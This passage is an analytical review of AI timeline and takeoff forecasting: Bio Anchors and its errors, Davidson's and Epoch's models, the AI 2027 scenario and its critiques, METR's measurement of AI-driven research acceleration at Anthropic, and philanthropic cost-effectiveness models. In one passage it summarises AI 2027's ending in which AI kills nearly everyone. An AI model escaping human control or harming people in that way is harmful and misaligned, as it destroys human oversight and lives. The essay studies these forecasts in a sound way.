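For each year, the model gives the probability that developers can afford the required compute. In a simplified version, each anchor is a single number. Once developers can afford the equivalent of 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, they have reached the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, so the probability is 30%, the combined weight of those anchors. At 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP they also reach the medium-horizon anchor, and the probability jumps to 60%. In the full model, Cotra spread each anchor over a wide range, so the probability rises gradually.

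Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 18% by 2036, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought reasonable people could defend medians from 2040 to 2090. When she released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs.

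### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her main reasons concerned what transformative AI would require. She had originally imagined a system that could do almost any remote job, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could then build the rest. If they made the field ten times faster, ten years of remaining work would take one. AI research also seemed suited to training with short horizons, and the first transformative systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

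Some evidence pointed the other way. Cotra was surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models, though OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later.

Cotra had also assumed that a network with ten times as many adjustable numbers needed about six times as much data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers get the best results from a given amount of computation by increasing the data tenfold as well. Developers could now build better systems with the same computation. But Cotra's method fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so the extra data raised the estimate of the computation needed and pushed the forecast later. One reader objected that learning how to train models more efficiently should never delay the expected date. This is a fair criticism of the model's structure, and changing a growth rate would not fix the problem.

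Another reader's question turned out to matter more than most of those about brains. The reader asked whether Cotra still expected algorithmic efficiency to double only every two and a half years, since newer data suggested that it was doubling every year.

### The growth rates compared with data

By 2025 Epoch AI had enough data to check the growth rates. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* used this data to test a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI that speeds up AI research. The computation used to train leading systems had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year. Together these made effective compute grow about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold under Davidson's original settings.

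Scott Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), with slightly different figures.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 follows from the other two forecast figures. The forecast total of 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 implied for the years after 2025, probably because Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast until then.

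Suppose a transformative system needs a trillion (10¹²) times the effective compute of 2020. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, reaching that level takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years, which is about 22 years at g = 3.6 and about 12 at g = 10.7. Correcting only the algorithmic figure reduces the 22 years to 13, and correcting only the computation figure reduces them to 18. These are not Cotra's dates, because she used a range of requirements and expected growth to slow.

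Cotra had based her algorithmic forecast mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image recognition programs and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

She then assumed slower algorithmic progress for transformative AI. Researchers could work directly on improving an image recognition score, but they had no such score for a transformative system. Such a system might also require advances in several areas at once. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that she expected many readers to change her assumption.

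Her adjustment was only part of the mistake, since the 12 orders of magnitude would still take about 18 years at the paper's own rate. Alexander blames the choice of task for the rest. By 2019 researchers had already found the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, and later studies found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress in language models are close to one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months, an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of roughly threefold progress a year, and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also gives a threefold annual reduction in development cost, from both better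 data and better training methods.

However, researchers can't observe algorithmic progress as directly as spending, so they infer it by comparing how much computation different models need to reach the same score. The two sources of growth may also be linked. A team at the University of Chicago, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the largest advances had needed large amounts of computation to develop and test. If so, part of the measured improvement in algorithms depended on the boom in spending and would slow with it. Extending the 10.7 figure into the future ignores this possibility.

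Cotra's spending forecast did better. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train, less than half of the $1 billion she had forecast. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost roughly $50 million. When researchers put the tournament's forecasts for spending, hardware and algorithms into Cotra's model, its median forecast moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

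### What the error shows

Alexander thinks the structure of the model was sound and one parameter, algorithmic progress, ruined the forecast. AI improved mainly because companies used more computation and made better use of it, as Cotra had assumed. He argues that with the right value for that parameter, the model would have given a date close to what many forecasters now expect, around 2030.

The growth data support the first half of this argument. The second half is weaker because Crox changed two inputs to reach 2030. In his update, the new growth rates alone moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so he lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone moved the date to 2032. Both together gave late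 2028, and the average across his central, aggressive and conservative scenarios was 2030. He attributes only about half of the shift to the growth rates and calls the other change more debatable.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also got a median of about 2030 by keeping Cotra's growth rates and replacing only her estimates of the computation required. The data show that her growth rates were too low, but they cannot confirm her computation estimates, because nobody has yet trained a system that meets her definition.

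Alexander argues that the choice of anchor made little difference because the extreme ones cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. That is true of the median, but someone who favours a different anchor will get a very different date. The table below shows how long effective compute, growing at a constant rate, would take to get from GPT-3's level to each anchor's median.

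| Anchor | Years from 2020 at 3.6 times a year | Years from 2020 at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 8 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 15 | 8 |
| Genome | 17 | 9 |
| Medium horizon | 20 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 24 | 13 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

At the forecast growth rate, moving from the short to the long horizon adds nine years, nearly as much as the error in the growth rates. At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median around the end of 2024. No transformative system appeared, which fits the low weight Cotra gave that anchor. Effective compute would pass the short-horizon median around 2028 and the medium-horizon median around 2031, so the anchors with most of the weight have not yet been tested.

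Alexander sees a test of the short horizon in results from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. By early 2026 the best systems could complete tasks of several hours, and since they were not yet transformative, he rules out an anchor of seconds. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a finished system can do. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next word, which has a very short horizon. The models' success at longer tasks may mean that short-horizon training works better than Cotra first thought.

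Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He thought nobody understood the relationship between brains and AI well enough to calculate a date from it. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. When pressed, he said Cotra's dates were too late.

So far Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction. His expectation of new methods is harder to judge because people disagree about what counts as a new method. From 2024, "reasoning" models improved by using more computation to answer each question, which Cotra's model did not track. Some critics consider this the kind of change he meant, while Alexander thinks it is too small to explain the error.

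Later critics have made the objection more precise by comparing Bio Anchors with ordinary rough estimates. If someone multiplies five guesses and each is typically wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But if one guess is wrong by a factor of a million, the product will be too, and estimating the other four more carefully won't help. Nor will averaging several anchors if none of them is closely related to the true requirement.

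This is a good argument against putting much trust in the anchors, but the exercise still produced some knowledge, since Cotra's reasoning about spending gave a much better forecast than the superforecasters did. Comparing forecasters' dates can't settle the argument. Yudkowsky bet at even odds in 2017 that AI would end humanity before 2030, and if humanity survives, that won't prove his objections to Bio Anchors wrong.

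Two other critics made claims that anyone could check before transformative AI arrived. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra had used fixed values for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improved. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, though he had two more years of data. In the 12-order illustration, if algorithmic efficiency is equally likely to grow by a factor of 1.3, 1.7 or 3 a year, the gap takes 22, 18 or 13 years to close. A forecast that uses only the first rate leaves out the 18- and 13-year results.

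The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about hardware but right that one or two poorly supported numbers could determine the result. Nostalgebraist had also noticed that the algorithmic forecast was based on one paper about image recognition. Cotra had provided an interactive version of the model and a range of alternative medians, so users could have found the same weakness by varying that input. But even her earliest median, 2040, was a decade later than the date Alexander now considers likely.

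Later modellers have mostly kept Cotra's treatment of growth and replaced the anchors. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines investment, hardware and algorithms in much the same way, but estimates the compute required from the measured performance of language models. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model used METR's measurements to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers. Both models rely on data about AI systems instead of comparisons with worms and genomes, but extrapolating from those data to transformative AI still requires judgment.

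### How Open Philanthropy used the forecast

Open Philanthropy paid for several long reports on questions that could affect its priorities. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* on Cold Takes that the date mattered because the sooner AI could automate scientific research, the more important it was to think about how to make the change go well. He found Bio Anchors the "most informative" forecast, with caveats about its many assumptions.

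He himself put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He drew on several sources, including surveys of AI researchers, but said his best guesses were similar to those of Bio Anchors. This is good evidence that the model influenced, or at least supported, the views of someone who directed the organisation's spending.

Karnofsky did not treat 2050 as a precise prediction. In a later post, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date, as the post's title put it. The error in algorithmic progress matters little for this use, because his claim that there was more than a 10% chance by 2036 becomes stronger if effective compute grows faster than Cotra expected.

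The effect on grants is much harder to establish. Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy and its allies had badly founded beliefs about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these beliefs were "in control of funding". He presented this as his belief and wanted others to check it. He also alleged that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views, it gave all the prize money to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk.

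Replies on LessWrong disputed this account. One commenter, describing what staff had believed at the time, wrote that most of the organisation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky attributed to it. According to the commenter, staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, and many personally expected AI earlier than the official forecasts. Someone who worked on Davidson's model wrote that its main argument, which led to earlier dates, was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT became popular. These are recollections by people involved, but they show why a funder's median forecast is a poor guide to its grants.

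A hypothetical example shows when the forecast's error could have affected funding. Suppose a funder must choose between a quick project worth 100 only if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and a slower one worth 60 only if it arrives later. With Cotra's 2020 estimate of an 18% chance by 2036, the quick project has an expected value of 18 and the slow one 49. With her revised 35%, the values are 35 and 39, so the slow project still wins. The quick project wins only if the chance exceeds 37.5%. A funder that believed the 2020 forecast might have favoured slow research for too long, but one already giving extra attention to early arrival might have made the same grants.

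Critics who say Bio Anchors made policy worse would need to identify work that a funder rejected or delayed because of the forecast, and show that the work would have helped. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published records that would settle this. The forecast may also have made some people more worried. In 2020, putting a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2050 was an early forecast by most standards. Kokotajlo, who became one of the best-known advocates of much earlier dates, has described his work as building on Cotra's.

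## Simulations of AI speeding up AI research, 2021 to 2026

Cotra's forecast assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate regardless of who did the research. AI companies now use AI to write code and run experiments, so better AI may speed up further AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. In later models, an explosion might not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

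### When growth accelerates and when it fades

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In a slightly adapted form, it is

Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and R is research effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

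Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of R^λ / A^β. The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency can double for each doubling of research effort while the growth rate stays constant. With r = 1, a field that doubles its research effort every year can double its efficiency every year, but its progress slows if the effort stops growing.

If AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency doubles the amount they do, R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. In the table below, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

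| Returns parameter r | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 months | 57 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 7 months | 3 months | 6 years |

With r at 1.25, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years, so the equation must stop applying before then. The difference between 0.8 and 1.25 is small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of r, but an explosion occurs only at the higher value. AI also does only part of the research today, and doubling its efficiency may fall far short of doubling research effort. In that case, r would have to be higher for the loop to sustain itself.

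### Davidson's model and GATE

In 2021, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used equations of this kind to study whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. He then built a more detailed model of AI development in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them.

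Davidson's best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as in Cotra's forecast, that would take ten years. According to a review on Astral Codex Ten, it takes about three years in Davidson's model, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The time is shorter because, as AI becomes more useful, investors spend more on training it and AI does more of the research on chips and algorithms.

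Davidson included bottlenecks by assuming that one kind of work cannot fully replace another. If AI did 80% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only five times faster. People can ease this limit by moving from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, and it disappears once AI can do everything. Much of the acceleration therefore comes late, when few tasks are left for people.

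Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, puts AI development inside a model of the economy. More computation lets AI automate more work, which raises output, and investors can spend some of that output on more computation. This loop is probably slower than the one inside a laboratory because it requires building chip factories and data centres.

*GATE* represents part of that delay with "adjustment costs", which make rapid investment more expensive than gradual investment. For example, if the extra cost rises with the square of the pace, doing two years of construction in one year doubles the total extra cost. Users can change the model's assumptions and policies online, so it has no single forecast to check. It is better suited to exploring what a set of assumptions implies than to predicting a date.

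### The models behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the following few years. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027 and then the rest of its research, while China steals one of its models and races to catch up. In one of the story's two endings, the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the US slows down long enough to keep control.

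The story AI 2027 came with forecasting models. The timelines model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One method extended the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The other started from scores on a test of AI research tasks and added time for the gaps between that test and real work.

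The takeoff model covered what happened next. For each step between milestones, it took an estimate of how long human researchers would need alone and divided it by how much AI would speed them up. For example, a step might take people four years alone. If AI makes them five times faster at the start and 25 times faster by the end, with the speed-up rising exponentially as the work advances, the step takes about five months. Nobody had measured either quantity, because the AI systems did not exist, so the result rested on the forecasters' judgment.

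In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The dates did not come straight from the timelines model. The writers wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, although a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and he later said the model's output was December 2028.

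### The dispute over the curve

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to how the model extended the trend in time horizons. The pseudonymous blogger's main target was the "superexponential" option, to which Lifland had given a 45% probability. Under this option, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The critique argued that neither theory nor past data justified this curve, and that the curve made the forecast insensitive to how capable AI was at the start.

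The second complaint is easy to check. In the table below, the first doubling of the horizon takes five months, and the goal is 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Horizon at the start | Months to the goal if every doubling takes 5 months | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 | 34 |
| 1 minute | 84 | 42 |
| 1 second | 114 | 45 |

Starting from a horizon 3,600 times shorter delays the first forecast by almost five years but the second, in which doubling times shrink, by only 11 months. In the second forecast, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months wherever it starts. Its date therefore depends much more on the modeller's choice of a 5-month first doubling, with each later doubling 10% shorter, than on the measured horizon.

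Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought titotal's alternative was less plausible. The authors expected some acceleration because a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so an AI that reached human ability might handle tasks of almost any length. This is a reasonable argument that the curve eventually bends upward, but it does not show when. Lifland said that someone who rejected the superexponential option should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely.

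He had already updated the model in June 2025, shortly before the critique appeared. titotal thought the update dealt with some of the objections but that most still applied. AI Futures Project's longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, admitted a few mistakes, disagreed with most of the criticism and denied that the model was bad. But the project was already preparing a replacement for the model.

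### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released at the end of December 2025, simulates the automation of coding, then of "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them), and then the rapid improvement that might follow. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

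By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had concluded that the first version's reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagreed about the shape of the curve. The project added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on "uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI.

Their simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for an automated coder is May 2028.

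Changing only the starting uplift can move the forecast date by more than two years. METR had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in one experiment, though it thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. Starting from 4, the uplift Anthropic's staff had reported, gives September 2027. The new method is better than the old one in this respect, because an experiment that measured uplift accurately would change the forecast.

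A reader objected that speeding up programmers is different from replacing them. An AI might make people 20 times faster and still be useless without them, so evidence of AI working alone should count for more. The full model partly addresses this by simulating which coding tasks AI can do without people, but its pace still depends on estimates of uplift.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, except for Lifland, who saw the simple uplift forecast first. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

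They also modeled a bottleneck that earlier versions had ignored, the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms. Including it made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Lifland still thought a shortage of data might delay progress, since the model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms.

### Grading the forecast

Most forecasts of transformative AI include nothing that can be checked before it arrives. *AI 2027* included dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue, data centres and public opinion, which its authors have since graded. They initially estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

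The results behind that average varied widely. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while revenue had reached 80%. Benchmark scores and data centres raised the average. Uplift matters most for the feedback loop, so the fairly good average was weak evidence for the takeoff model. A defender of the forecast replied that revenue had since risen above the prediction.

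In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the story's. This range is not directly comparable with the 65% figure because the project had removed some of the older predictions. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the story began, which made later progress look further behind. At 75% of the story's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 28 months, and an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

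AI 2027's clearest misses were about people and governments. The scenario has the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but its authors had seen no sign of this. Their worst numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen. They did better on the gap between Chinese and American systems, which they predicted would be about six months and later measured at about seven.

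The modelers' own forecasts have moved in both directions. When they released the new model in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at mid-2028, and the August update made it slightly earlier. Lifland thinks his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder has held up better than the first model's December 2028. He had chosen a later date than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes.

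Since August the authors have made clear that they are forecasting what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The dates are now easier to interpret but harder to grade, because if governments or companies slow down and the predicted events don't happen on time, nobody will know whether they otherwise would have.

### The September 2026 estimate

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computation. They did not try to predict a date. In their model, progress keeps accelerating only if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the returns parameter r, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from better algorithms.

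They put r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and put the third quantity at about 6.5. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%.

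Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI was giving engineers little measurable help. Engineers surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them four times as productive, which would mean a gain of about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). Passing the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain, and even the fourfold figure was probably too high, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But they thought it was getting stronger and did not rule out that it would become self-sustaining soon.

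This conclusion is sensitive to r. They cite another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. With research inputs still tripling, r would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 8%, just below the 9% from the survey. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months, which would lower r again. The estimate shows which measurements matter, but it is too uncertain to determine whether companies are above or below the threshold.

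Even a self-sustaining loop could run out, in what the paper calls a "growth spurt". For example, if training has two steps that use equal amounts of computation and AI can improve only one of them, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Making that step ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Researchers may also need more computation to test ideas, and some algorithms help only in very large training runs. AI might even become much better at improving its own algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere, because programs are easier to check than most other work.

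### METR's measurement and the November forecasts

Seven weeks later METR, where Cunningham works, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

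If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, this is a very large change. Suppose Anthropic's effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI's data gave for leading systems. Growth 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale would be about 112-fold a year. If training computation still grew fourfold a year, algorithms would have to improve 28-fold a year. Some of the gain may instead reflect progress specific to the kinds of tasks in the index.

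According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR also found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made checking harder but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. He also thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

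A doubling of the pace does not show that the loop is self-sustaining. Growth also jumps when a company first gives its researchers a powerful new tool, then fades if r is too low. The two cases would look the same at first. Anthropic could distinguish them by holding its staff and computation fixed while METR measured whether progress still accelerated, but a company competing for the lead is unlikely to run that experiment voluntarily.

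The finding still surprised the *AI 2027* team. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August he had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now everyone on the team expected one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

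They tried several ways of revising the forecast. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the old model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. But those runs came from the extreme end of the model's range, so this result depends on trusting the model in conditions that were very unlikely under the model itself. When they kept only the runs that also had a speed-up of just 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. They called their analysis of what had gone wrong "highly preliminary".

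The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about the size of the revision. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warned against plans that depended on a single date. He also thought forecasters should have changed their minds earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that Anthropic's estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times came six weeks before METR's report. Much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had kept for internal use, so someone looking only at released models could have missed the change.

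### What readers took from *AI 2027*

The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, read *AI 2027* and mentioned it in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. His answer concerned the rivalry between the US and China, which is central to the story, and did not depend on the timelines model or any date. He could have given it without reading the story, since American officials were already worried about Chinese AI.

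That is evidence that people paid attention to the work, but not that it changed a decision. No law, government order or laboratory policy appears to cite the timelines or takeoff model as its basis. The authors recommend specific measures, and in August 2026 they changed the model so that it could estimate the effect of limiting the computation available for AI development. This comes closer than the original scenario to giving officials a list of options, though they would still have to decide whether to trust the model.

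The simulations may have had more effect on private decisions. titotal complained that people were making life decisions based on poor models, and a reader replied by asking which better models to use instead. Someone deciding whether to change career or save for retirement has to make assumptions about the future. But anyone who read *AI 2027* as a forecast for 2027 was assuming an earlier date than the median forecasts of its timelines model and most of its authors.

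The date in the title may therefore have had an influence separate from the equations and the plot. Some authors seem to have regarded the scenario as the main point, while much of the public discussion was about when it would happen. Internal memos could show what officials relied on. A memo that cited a growth rate or tested a different assumption would suggest that they had used the model, while one that described stolen software or a race with China would suggest that they had relied on the story.

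The later revisions provide another test. The forecasts moved from about 2027 or 2028 to late 2029 and then back to 2027, while the story stayed the same. An official who relied on the forecasts should have become less worried about immediate danger in December 2025 and more worried in November 2026. An official whose views did not change was probably responding to the story or to something else. Researchers could also randomly give legislative staff the story without dates, the forecasts without the story, or both, and then ask which policies they would support.

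## Models built to guide philanthropic spending, 2020 to 2026

Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority without a quantitative model, years before Cotra wrote her forecast. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* traces the decision to informal talks with researchers and investors, an open letter and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and others at the organisation did not trust expert surveys or extrapolation to anticipate breakthroughs.

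A funder that has chosen a cause still has to decide how much to spend on it, when to spend it, and what to give up elsewhere. From about 2020, several groups, some of which were also seeking funding, built models for those decisions.

### Resilient foods and AI safety

Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block much of the sun for years, and most survivors might starve. Resilient foods are those that people could still produce in these conditions, such as seaweed, mushrooms and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared research on these foods with AI safety research. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, paid for the work.

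For the foods, the model multiplies the annual chance of a catastrophe, the number of years the research stays useful, the share of humanity's long-term potential that the catastrophe would destroy, and the share of that loss the research would prevent. It then divides the product by the cost. David Denkenberger supplied one set of inputs, partly from a survey of researchers, and Anders Sandberg supplied another.

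| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the research would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Long-term potential lost if food output suddenly falls by 10% | 13% | 0.03% |
| Years the research stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

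The survey version takes its chance of war from the 2013 fault tree by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler. That model's average was about 2% a year, which falls below 0.8% after updating on 47 years without an inadvertent war.

In the survey version of the model, the next dollar spent on foods does 400 times as much for the long-term future as a dollar added to an AI safety field expected to spend $3 billion, with 98% confidence that foods are the better choice. In Sandberg's version, the ratio is 100 and the confidence is 99%. Returns diminish as the easy work gets done, so by the time foods have received about $100 million, the ratio in the survey version has fallen to 6 and the confidence to 84%.

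The result for the next dollar reversed only when the team set three inputs to their pessimistic extremes in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. The inputs are not independent, which makes this less reassuring. Someone who overestimates the harm of a food crisis may well overestimate the benefit of preparing for one. Only eight of the 32 researchers who received the survey answered it, and four of those eight were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which coordinates work on these foods and ran the survey. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge these biases and say that uncertainty about the theory matters more than anything inside the model.

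The two versions also differ by a factor of about 400 in their estimates of how much a 10% fall in food output would damage the distant future. In the survey version, preparing for such shortfalls is worth about as much as preparing for nuclear war, while in Sandberg's it is worth about a hundredth as much.

A companion model, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, gave 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on preparing for a loss of industry would be more cost-effective than AI safety work. The same team still wrote that AI safety was more important overall and should get more money in total. Both claims can be true because the first money spent in a small, neglected field can do more good than it would elsewhere, but the returns fall as spending grows.

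This work does not seem to have changed how any large budget was spent. Neither the Centre for Effective Altruism nor Open Philanthropy has published an account attributing a grant to the comparison.

### What a reduction in risk costs

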